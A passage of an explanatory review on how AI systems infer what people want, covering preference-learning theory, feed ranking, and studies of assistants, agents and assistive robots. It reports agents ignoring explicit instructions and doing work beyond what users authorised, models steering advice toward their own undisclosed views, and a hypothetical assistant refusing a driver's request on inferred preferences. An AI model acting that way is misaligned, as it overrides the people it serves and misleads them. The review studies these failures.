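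A method's distortion measures how much utility it loses in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and 2 means people get half of what they could have had.

In the model, each person has her own utilities, between 0 and 1, and makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on them. Everyone has the same rationality parameter, β, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(β)), which is 1% when β is about 4.6.

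The possible loss grows as people become more careful. In the college-aid example, a richer student loses 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale from hearing about the grant, and a poorer student gains 1.

| β | How often the grant information wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 30% |
| No slips | 20% |

At low values of β, the richer students choose the grant information nearly half the time because they hardly care, while the poorer students choose it more consistently, so the error rates show which group has more at stake. At high values of β, both groups rarely choose their worse option, so this difference disappears and the fitted reward follows the majority's preference. If we value each student's worse option at 0, the average utility is 0.2 with the grant information and 0.08 without it, so leaving it out gives a distortion of 2.5.

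Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many options. For large β this is roughly β/2. In the population they use for the proof, a small minority values one special option at 1 and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. They balance the two groups so that every comparison splits 50/50, and no method can then find the special option except by luck.

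### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches this limit. It works directly with the table of which answers beat which, instead of with scores. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy and draw an answer from it. A randomly chosen person picks the answer they prefer, and the player who drew it wins. The method looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

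In the three-answer example, that policy is to always give A, since A beats both other answers. When no answer beats all the others, the policy chooses among several at random. If three equal factions rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, it gives each answer a third of the time. When there are too many possible answers to list, the chatbot approaches such a policy by training against versions of itself.

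The guarantee follows in two steps. Gölz and colleagues first show that a win rate says something about average utility, even though the Boltzmann curve isn't straight, because one can enclose the curve between straight lines. With β at 4.6, for any policies x and y,

win rate of x over y − 0.5 ≤ 1.15 × average utility of x − 0.49 × average utility of y

Let x be the Nash policy and y the policy with the highest average utility. Nobody knows which policy y is, but the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy, so the left side is at least 0. The best average is therefore at most 1.15/0.49, or about 2.34, times the Nash average. Standard training only ensures that its highest-scoring answer does well against a typical opponent, so it gives no such direct comparison with the best policy.

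| | Standard training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can adopt any policy | About β | About β/2 |
| It must stay close to the original model | Exponential in β or worse | About β/2 |

The entries are worst-case distortions for large β. Gölz and colleagues had shown only that the top-left entry lies between β and a multiple of β². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, closed most of this gap by proving that standard training is never worse than twice the best possible guarantee. With β at 4.6, their proof lowers the limit on distortion from 5.5 to 4.7, so the improvement is small unless people make very few slips. They prove the same limit for a rule that ranks each answer by how many other answers it beats in a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues say that many developers in effect use this rule, because they replace the individual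 votes on each comparison with the majority's choice before fitting the reward.

The bottom row matters because developers normally limit how far training can move a chatbot from the original model. Suppose most people love answer C, mildly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. The original chatbot almost never gives C, and the limit stops training from changing that, so in practice training can only favor A or B. But if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C, which is rarely. With the right proportions, the minority's votes give B slightly more wins than A, and the trained chatbot favors B, which almost nobody wants. Nash learning avoids this by comparing only policies that the chatbot could adopt.

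This failure can happen only when the answers people compare differ greatly from those the original chatbot tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the two sets of answers match.

Nash learning isn't always better either. In the three-answer example, it picks A and standard training picks B. Suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, and the minority values B at 0.2, C at 0.1 and A at 0. A is then worth 0.6 on average and B is worth 0.14. But if the majority values B at 0.9 and the minority values it at 1, A is still worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.94. People rank the answers the same way in both cases, so neither method can distinguish the two cases.

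### Still one policy for everyone

With only two options, Nash learning follows majority rule. If the students answer without mistakes, Nash learning leaves out the grant information, just as standard training does. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if slightly more than half of people prefer one of two answers, both methods give that answer every time, so a tiny shift in opinion reverses the result.

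They want a policy to give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first. Picking a person at random and giving her favourite answer would do this exactly, but comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each answer first, so they build an approximation. Proportional shares also have drawbacks. In the college-aid example, every student would hear about the grant a fifth of the time, whether or not she needed it. Alipour and Goyal also prove that the random-person rule's distortion can grow in proportion to the number of options.

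These policies all treat everyone alike. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that gives everyone the same mixture of answers achieves an average of 1/2, while a policy that gives each user the answer they value achieves 1. Distortion doesn't measure this loss. Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best single policy for everyone, so a method that achieves 1/2 here counts as perfect.

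The guarantee for Nash learning also covers only the population as a whole, not groups within it. To test how much this matters, Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one error-free comparison per person. They trained several policies on the comparisons and measured the distortion for six overlapping groups, such as people of a certain age or level of coffee expertise. They repeated the test with ratings that a language model, playing different personas, gave to six explanations of why the sky is blue.

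| Policy | Distortion in the worst-served group, coffee | Same, answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Policy that depends on a person's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

For coffee, Nash learning raised the average across everyone but served the worst-off group less well than random choice did. Random choice did badly in the second test partly because two of the six answers were wrong. Brodkey and colleagues chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, so the gaps may be larger than for typical groups. Even so, the losses are modest. The worst-served group got about three-quarters of what the best fixed policy would have given it, although the theory sets no limit on distortion when people choose without error, as the simulated people do.

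### Someone has to lose

A defender of standard training can reply that any shared system must settle disagreements somehow, and that Borda count is a respectable way to do it. It favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual complaint that this rewards blandness, but bland answers may be better than divisive ones for a chatbot with millions of users.

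Average utility isn't obviously the right goal either. Suppose 20% of users would each gain 10 from a chatbot that mocks a religious minority, and the other 80% would each lose 1. As in the college-aid example, which uses the same numbers, the average favours the 20%. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be good or bad, and warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Giving stronger preferences more weight would also give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

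An average also doesn't show how utility is distributed among people. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's utilities together, another standard measure of welfare, ranks the first answer higher. Adding or averaging utilities also requires a common scale, on which one student's 10 is ten times another's 1, and people's comparisons between answers don't provide one.

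This is a good defence of having a voting rule, and a fair one of Borda count in particular, but it doesn't justify how developers came to use Borda count. They set out to estimate one reward that everyone shares and got the voting rule as a side effect, so nobody had to ask whether a minority's votes were mistakes or whether the minority had more at stake. The rule's results also depend on arbitrary features of the data, such as how many paraphrases of an answer it contains.

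The defence applies only where people must share one answer. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, that can affect people other than the user, so users can't each have their own rule. But whether it mentions the Pell Grant affects almost nobody except the student asking, and it could ask her whether she needs help paying for college.

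## Has this been seen in systems that people use?

Researchers have documented parts of it, such as feeds that misjudge what people want to see and assistants that ignore instructions or push their own views on users. But none of the studies below found a product in everyday use refusing a clear request because it had inferred that the person wanted something else. The closest case to the navigation assistant's refusal is still Yang's report of chatbots that withhold or alter a letter when the request contradicts the earlier conversation.

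### Feeds that treat clicks as wants

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Such a system treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see the tweet. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

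The model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1", which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a thoughtful "system 2", which considers the value of the rest of the session. Each item triggers system 1 with probability p, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, there is also a probability 1 − q that all further items will have no value to system 2. Viewing each item means giving up W, the value of what the user could be doing instead.

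It follows that a session lasts, on average,

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items.

The first term counts the items she wants, and the second counts those she watches after she has had enough. Suppose each item she wants is worth 2 to her, W is 1, and q is 0.9, so she wants ten items on average.

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items watched | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
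| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (29 if she opened the app) | 0 (−9 if she opened the app) |

As the content becomes more gripping, sessions get longer and she gets less out of them, until she stops opening the app. A platform that takes long sessions as a sign of happy users would think it was steadily improving until she quit. But longer sessions can also mean that she gets more out of them. If p stays at 0.5 and better content makes her want 20 items instead of ten, she watches 21 and gains 19. The platform could hardly tell this from the case where she watches 19 items and gains 1 if it looked only at session length.

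Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, so the harm in their model comes entirely from misreading people. The model is theoretical and isn't based on user data. It also assumes that system 2's wishes are what the person really wants, the kind of assumption Infante and colleagues reject.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed users both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

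Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the most recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets were also angrier (by 0.47) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for political content, the tweets that kept people there were not the ones they said they wanted.

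The overall result suggests that engagement was a reasonable guide to most tweets, and the differences in what users wanted were small in both directions. Users' stated wishes are also not a neutral standard. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what each user had asked for, anger fell, but hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. Most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side.

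The audit covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It did not measure lasting harm. Experiments that the paper cites found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. The audit also did not observe the algorithm overriding users' instructions. Users could switch to the chronological feed, so the algorithm inferred what they wanted only when they had not given an instruction.

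### Do language models expect people to be rational?

A chatbot may learn a model of human behaviour from its training, even though nobody writes one in by hand. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, looked for such a model in the leading language models of early 2024. They asked the language models to predict the choices people had made in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10.

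When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict which gambles people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payout. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for people were.

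They then tested the reverse inference, from choices to wants. The models ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with that of a standard rational model, which applies Bayes' rule to the Boltzmann formula, and at 0.97 with human volunteers' ranking. People also seem to assume that others are more rational than they are, so someone who checks a chatbot's inference about what another person wants may miss the error because they would make the same one.

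These experiments measured predictions, and no system acted on those predictions. The standard is also strict, because someone who takes a certain $5 over an even chance of $11 goes against the average payout but may just be cautious.

### Past choices against written wishes

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested a newer model on similar gambles. They had 267 American adults make 13 choices between lotteries and then write a note telling an AI agent how to choose for them. The participants later made 13 new choices themselves, which the researchers compared with the agents' choices. The agents' choices could determine a participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write a useful note.

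| What Claude Opus 4.5 was given | Share of new choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written note | 71% |
| Her 13 past choices | 74% |

A standard economic model correctly predicted people's behaviour 75% of the time, about as often as Claude, a leading language model. The economic model uses the old assumption that people make Boltzmann-style errors, and it estimates how much risk each person accepts.

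People whose choices violated the standard theory of rational choice were harder to predict. One violation is to prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but to prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so the theory requires the same preference in both pairs. Each such reversal lowered the match by about 4 percentage points for agents that had the note and by about 3 for agents that had the choices.

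The most relevant result comes from Ellis and Huang, who found that an agent working from a person's note and one working from her past choices disagreed on about a quarter of the new problems. When an agent had both kinds of information, Claude followed the note in 67% of these conflicts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Across all problems, Claude followed past choices against the note about 8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 14%.

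This is close to the driver's situation, but the notes gave general guidance rather than instructions to choose a particular lottery, and past choices were on average the slightly better guide. Following words too closely can also go wrong, as in Ellis and Huang's example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover. People also didn't know which method suited them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of participants chose the better one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

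### What assistants remember about people

Many assistants now store notes about their users, similar to the navigation assistant's record of nine evenings on the motorway. They can also learn what people want by talking to them. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) reports that language models can generally uncover unstated preferences in conversation, though their success varies greatly with the task.

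Assistants also infer too much about their users. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models on 150 invented users. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of personal claims went beyond the evidence. The rate was 27% for concrete tasks such as suggesting a gift and 59% for imaginative ones such as describing the user's apartment. An unsupported guess can enter the assistant's memory and influence later answers.

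An assistant can remember a person's preference correctly and still apply it in the wrong place. Someone who likes jokes in her chats may not want any in a letter to the tax office. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models hold back a stored preference when it would be inappropriate in a message to a third party. Models that followed preferences more strongly also misapplied them more often, and neither better reasoning nor instructions to be selective fully solved the problem.

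*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found a gap of about 40% between models and humans in judging which of several remembered preferences apply to a request. In one case, a user asked for a gift for a cat, and unrelated memories pushed the answer towards something suitable for a party. This is a milder form of the driver's problem, because the assistant responds to the request but bends the answer towards an old preference. The tests used constructed cases, so they don't show how often this happens to real users or how much it harms them.

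### Advice that leans towards the model's own view

An assistant can also substitute its own opinion for the user's. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 questions with no correct answer, ranging from student debt to wedding etiquette. They first made each model pick a side on each question, then asked it for advice twice, once as a user who leaned towards that side and once as a user who leaned the other way.

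Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the tested model had picked. The average of the tested model's score when the user agrees with it and its score when she doesn't measures the influence of the model's own view. Half the difference between those two scores measures the influence of the user's view. If a model scores +3 when the user agrees with it and −1 when she doesn't, its own view has an influence of 1 and hers has 2.

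All six models could argue either side when asked to, and showed almost no trace of their own views. They differed when someone wanted help thinking a question through. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly leaned the way the user did. Grok 4.6 pushed its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Every model pushed its view more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy.

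When the user disagreed with the model's side, 46% of replies criticised only the user's position, compared with 16% when the user agreed. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not disclose that the model had its own view. The researchers found a signal inside the three open-weight models that tracked whether the model agreed with the user. Pushing against this signal reversed the advice in two of the three models, while a random push of the same strength did not, so the model's own view helps cause the lean.

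This differs from treating a person's choice as a slip, because the model's opinion is about student debt, not about what the user wants, and she still makes the decision. The prompts were scripted, so nobody's decision changed. Pradhan and colleagues worry that people who consult the same assistant for years will drift towards its opinions, but that remains a conjecture. Earlier studies they cite found that a chatbot's advice can change people's judgements, though the effect of ordinary conversation can be too small to detect.

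### Agents that ignore instructions

User complaints show more directly what happens when assistants act. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 cases where an AI agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. The agent ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of these cases, departed from the expected course (such as a plan the user had approved) in 11.5%, and did work outside the task in 7.5%.

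These shares of reported failures don't show how often agents fail. People tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and most of the forums were about coding or running models at home. The share of complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months, which may mean newer models follow instructions better.

The complaints are good evidence that agents act against what people ask, but weak evidence about why, because the categories describe only what the agent did. An agent that ignores an instruction may have lost track of it, misunderstood it, or calculated that the user would prefer something else, and a Reddit post rarely contains enough information to tell which. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Of the 17 asked about the opposite failure, in which agents defer to the user despite contrary evidence, 15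 had experienced it.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 computer science students using OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails and run commands. According to a summary by Mittal and colleagues, users often regretted delegating a task when the agent did more than they had authorised, even if they rated the outcome a success.

### Robot arms that share control

Some robots override people a little at a time, by blending their commands with the computer's:

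executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the robot does. Many systems increase α as they become more confident about the person's goal. If α is 0.75 and she pushes the joystick fully left while the robot's own command is to move right at the same speed, the arm moves right at half that speed. So when the robot is confident but wrong about her goal, it overrides her even as she steers against it.

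Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people pick up objects with a robot arm at different values of α. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less in control. The correlation between path length and felt control was 0.52. People's sense of control fell even though the researchers had given the robot the correct target, so it didn't have to infer where they wanted to go.

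The participants then set α themselves with a dial. Their average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, near full assistance in 20%, and at no assistance in about 5%. These settings are limited evidence of their preferences, because the dial started each trial at 0.5, which may have drawn people towards that value. In two-thirds of the trials, they did not change the setting after the trial began. The participants came from the general population, and people who depend on such an arm may feel differently.

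Collier and colleagues describe an earlier study that did involve likely users, people with spinal cord injuries who tried manual control and full automation over three weeks. Automation took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In another study, people who could tune the blending themselves chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it. A system that infers only where someone wants the arm to go is missing a feature of her reward if she also cares about moving it there herself.

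Automation doesn't always have this drawback. Collier and colleagues cite a driving study in which help with slowing down eased the trade-off between felt control and driving performance. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that people felt more in control of a software agent whose autonomy depended on the risk than of one with no autonomy, although the second gave them more direct oversight. These studies mostly measured a feeling of control, and did not test a car or robot that mistook a person's goal and caused an injury.

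### What assistants are told to do

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI revised the Spec and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Under the revised Spec, models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat an instruction as the clearest evidence of what people value.

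Under this rule, an assistant should normally take the river road when the driver asks for it, though the word "ordinarily" allows exceptions. An instruction is still evidence of what someone values, as in the theory of obedience, but the rule gives it more weight than the navigation assistant did. That assistant gave the driver's request the same weight as any one of her earlier trips.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written set of principles called a constitution. Ellis and Huang say this approach explicitly prioritises a user's stated goals, and they suggest this is why Claude followed people's notes more often than GPT-5.4 did. But their experiment compared two finished models, so it can't show that the training caused the difference. They also ran it before OpenAI's October revision.

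A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour, but a direct test would be simple to run. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether assistants support people's control over their own lives, describes one that was considered but left out of the final six. The assistant would have to follow harmless but tedious instructions, such as making an edit, undoing it and making it again. The paper argues that the assistant should usually comply even if it can't see the point, because the user may not have time to explain.

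## Can a system learn how people err, instead of assuming it?

To describe people's mistakes more accurately than random noise does, some researchers have written particular biases into the behavioural model by hand, and others have tried to make a system learn the biases from data.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) specifies the biases by hand. Its system simultaneously infers what a person wants, what she wrongly believes and how impatient she is. It does this by using Bayes' rule to compare many combinations of rewards, beliefs, discount rates and values of β.

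In their main example, someone walks through a small town to get lunch, and the shortest path to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. Suppose she is a hyperbolic discounter, like the procrastinator in the second section, with k = 1. The café is worth 12 to her and a doughnut is worth 5. The shop is three steps from where she starts, and the café is five.

| Where she is | Café | Doughnut |
|---|---|---|
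| At the start | 12/6 = 2 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| At the shop door | 12/3 = 4 | 5/1 = 5 |

She sets off for the café but ends up eating a doughnut. Evans and colleagues call such a person *naive* because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. A *sophisticated* discounter foresees this, so she takes a seven-step detour to the café if it avoids the shop. At that distance the café is worth 12/8 = 1.5 to her, more than the doughnut she would otherwise give in to.

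A Boltzmann-rational model can explain either walk only as noise. Another branch of the doughnut shop is nearer to the start, so someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone there. Someone who simply wanted the café would have walked straight to it. Once the model allows for temptation, the first walk puts limits on how much she values the café. If a doughnut is worth 5, the café must be worth more than 7.5, or she wouldn't have set out for it, and less than 15, or she would have walked past the shop.

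Over three trips, the walker ate doughnuts twice and took the detour to the café once. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts. The system put the probability that she prefers the café at 59%, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. That is weak support, because the margin of error on the 54% includes an even split. The result was clearer among 120 people who had already seen her choose the café on earlier trips, and who rated temptation as the best explanation for both the doughnut and the detour.

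Without that background, people more often suggested explanations other than temptation, such as a simple preference or a false belief. For example, the walker may have been heading for a noodle shop on the detour without knowing it was closed. The system also found these explanations more likely than temptation.

Because the walker is imaginary, these experiments can only show that the system reasons much as people do. People may be wrong, and the tests of language models in the previous section suggest that people overestimate each other's rationality. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

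### Learning the bias from data

Specifying a bias by hand helps only if it is the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

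They therefore trained a neural network as the behavioural model. The network turns a map and a reward into a policy. To infer a reward, the system holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the resulting policy matches what the person did.

Learning how people err also requires assumptions. One is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues tried two alternatives for a second assumption. In one, people are close to optimal, so they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust to people's behaviour. In the other, the system already knows the person's reward in some tasks, so it can learn her biases there and use them to infer her rewards elsewhere.

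When Daniel Filan asked about the paper in a later interview, Shah called the version with known rewards unrealistic in practice. Filan suggested a partial solution from economics experiments, which can pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one. But this holds only for people who follow the standard theory of rational choice, and some participants in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment did not.

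Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids. Six made no random slips: an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a robot obtained by acting on what it had inferred.

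| Behavioural model | People without random slips | People with random slips | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near optimality, then learns | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

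On average, the learned models beat the better of the two fixed ones by 6 to 10 percentage points. But as the bottom row shows, an exact planner that wrongly assumed optimality did better than either learned model for people without random slips, because the networks planned less accurately. Errors also mattered less in these grids, since a robot that has found the best square can collect most of the reward even if it is wrong about the rest.

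Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need a middle ground between assuming people's biases and learning them entirely, at least until networks improved. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, and language models now learn a lot about human behaviour from text, but better networks still need the second assumption.

When Shah and colleagues dropped the near-optimal starting point and let the network and the reward adjust together, the robot got about 3% of the maximum reward. This version had learned almost nothing about what people wanted, yet it predicted their behaviour better than the others did. On new maps with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of the optimal planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimality.

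### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved that this can happen, in the paper whose definition of overriding appeared earlier. (Its published title is *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.) They suppose that a system knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help. The system looks for a reward R and a behavioural model p that together produce her policy π:

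p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every reward R, however absurd, some behavioural model makes this equation true. The proof takes p to be the model that outputs π for every reward. Under this model, her behaviour is no evidence against R.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward it can't rule out.

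Three explanations fit any person's behaviour perfectly:

| Explanation | Her reward | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | She does what she does, whatever the reward |
| Perfectly greedy | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perfectly anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

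All three predict the driver's nine evenings on the motorway and her request for the river road. Under the first, nothing the navigation assistant does to her matters. Under the second, she never makes a mistake, even if someone drugs or deceives her. Under the third, everything she does is the worst thing she could do, so a helpful assistant should prevent all of it.

### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

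Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't dismiss these explanations by preferring simpler theories, as scientists usually do with explanations that look like tricks. They measure an explanation's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that describes everything the driver would do has a million lines. Any explanation that fits her behaviour must be nearly that long, because applying its behavioural model to its reward gives her policy. The three explanations above take only a few lines more than the million. The greedy reward, for instance, adds an instruction to award 1 whenever an action matches the policy. All three are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible explanation.

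A second argument starts from the explanation we would consider sensible, that the driver wants to get home quickly and is fairly good at it, apart from certain biases. Another explanation reverses the sign of her reward, so that she wants to get home slowly, and adds a line to the behavioural model that reverses it back before she plans. The two reversals cancel, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. The second is only a line or so longer, but a system that acted on it would try to make her journeys as long as possible.

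The proofs of both results assume that the programming language can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, in a few lines. Without this assumption, someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable language meets the condition, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

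They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the three empty ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, though people from different cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds. People have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes.

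If that conjecture is right, preferring simpler explanations means favouring the wrong ones. Even if it is wrong, the sensible explanation is only as simple as its opposite, so we still can't use simplicity to choose between them.

### Which assumption should one add?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions*, claims about what counts as a reward or a mistake that no observation of behaviour can supply. They compare this with David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what counts as a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is also a normative assumption, though engineers tend to adopt it for convenience.

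Near-optimality is a natural assumption, and Shah and colleagues used it. It excludes the anti-greedy driver and the one who secretly wants to be late, but not the perfectly greedy driver, who is optimal by definition. In the grid experiments, the system couldn't arrive at that explanation because its rewards could depend only on places, not on actions. So it needed an assumption about what people care about as well as one about how well they choose.

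A system could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose hand loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds one particular pair of cards. Bob is betting very confidently, but she stays in. She may want money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to have those cards, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has them. Her action is the same in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

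If we could inspect her reasoning and see whether she used the odds or Bob's manner, we could tell which she wanted. But we would still be assuming that the parts of her reasoning mean what they appear to mean. That assumption is easy to make about a program when a programmer has labelled a variable "probability of winning", but the parts of a brain have no labels.

One could also assume that what a person says about her own mistakes is a better guide to her values than her habits are. The driver's opinion after she gets home would then determine whether taking the river road was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's assessments of their own values change with trivial details such as the order of the questions. Self-reports are therefore unreliable, but so are the alternatives, and this assumption at least lets the driver correct the assistant when it is wrong about her.

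### How accurate must the error model be?

No model of human error will be perfect, even with sensible assumptions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a nearly correct model yields a nearly correct reward. They proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies when the possible actions form a continuous range, such as the positions of a dial from 0 to 1. Suppose the system sees someone set the dial to 0.9 and infers that she likes high settings. She may behave almost exactly as the system assumes, except that if she likes very low settings, she is far more likely than it assumes to choose a position extremely close to 0.9. This exception affects such a narrow range that it barely changes her overall behaviour. But that range includes the one setting the system saw, so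 the inferred reward is almost the opposite of the true one.

Hong and colleagues prove that for any assumed model and any set of observations, a person with such a quirk could exist. They consider such a person very unlikely, because the quirk would have to match the data exactly.

The encouraging result excludes people like this. It requires that, as a reward changes steadily in one direction, an action that has become less likely doesn't become more likely again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making the chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. The precise condition is *strong log-concavity*, and both the person and the assumed model must satisfy it. The data must also single out one best-fitting reward. Then

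average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The error is the distance between the numbers that specify the inferred reward and those that specify the true one. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. The limit on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so reducing the divergence to a quarter halves the limit on the error.

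This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a tiny mistake about the discount factor can ruin the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards and assume that the data are enough to identify a single one, which rules out the huge undetectable rewards in Skalse and Abate's proof. But their guarantee can be loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula limits the divergence to about 8.9, which is large enough for one person to always take an action that the other takes once in 7,000 times.

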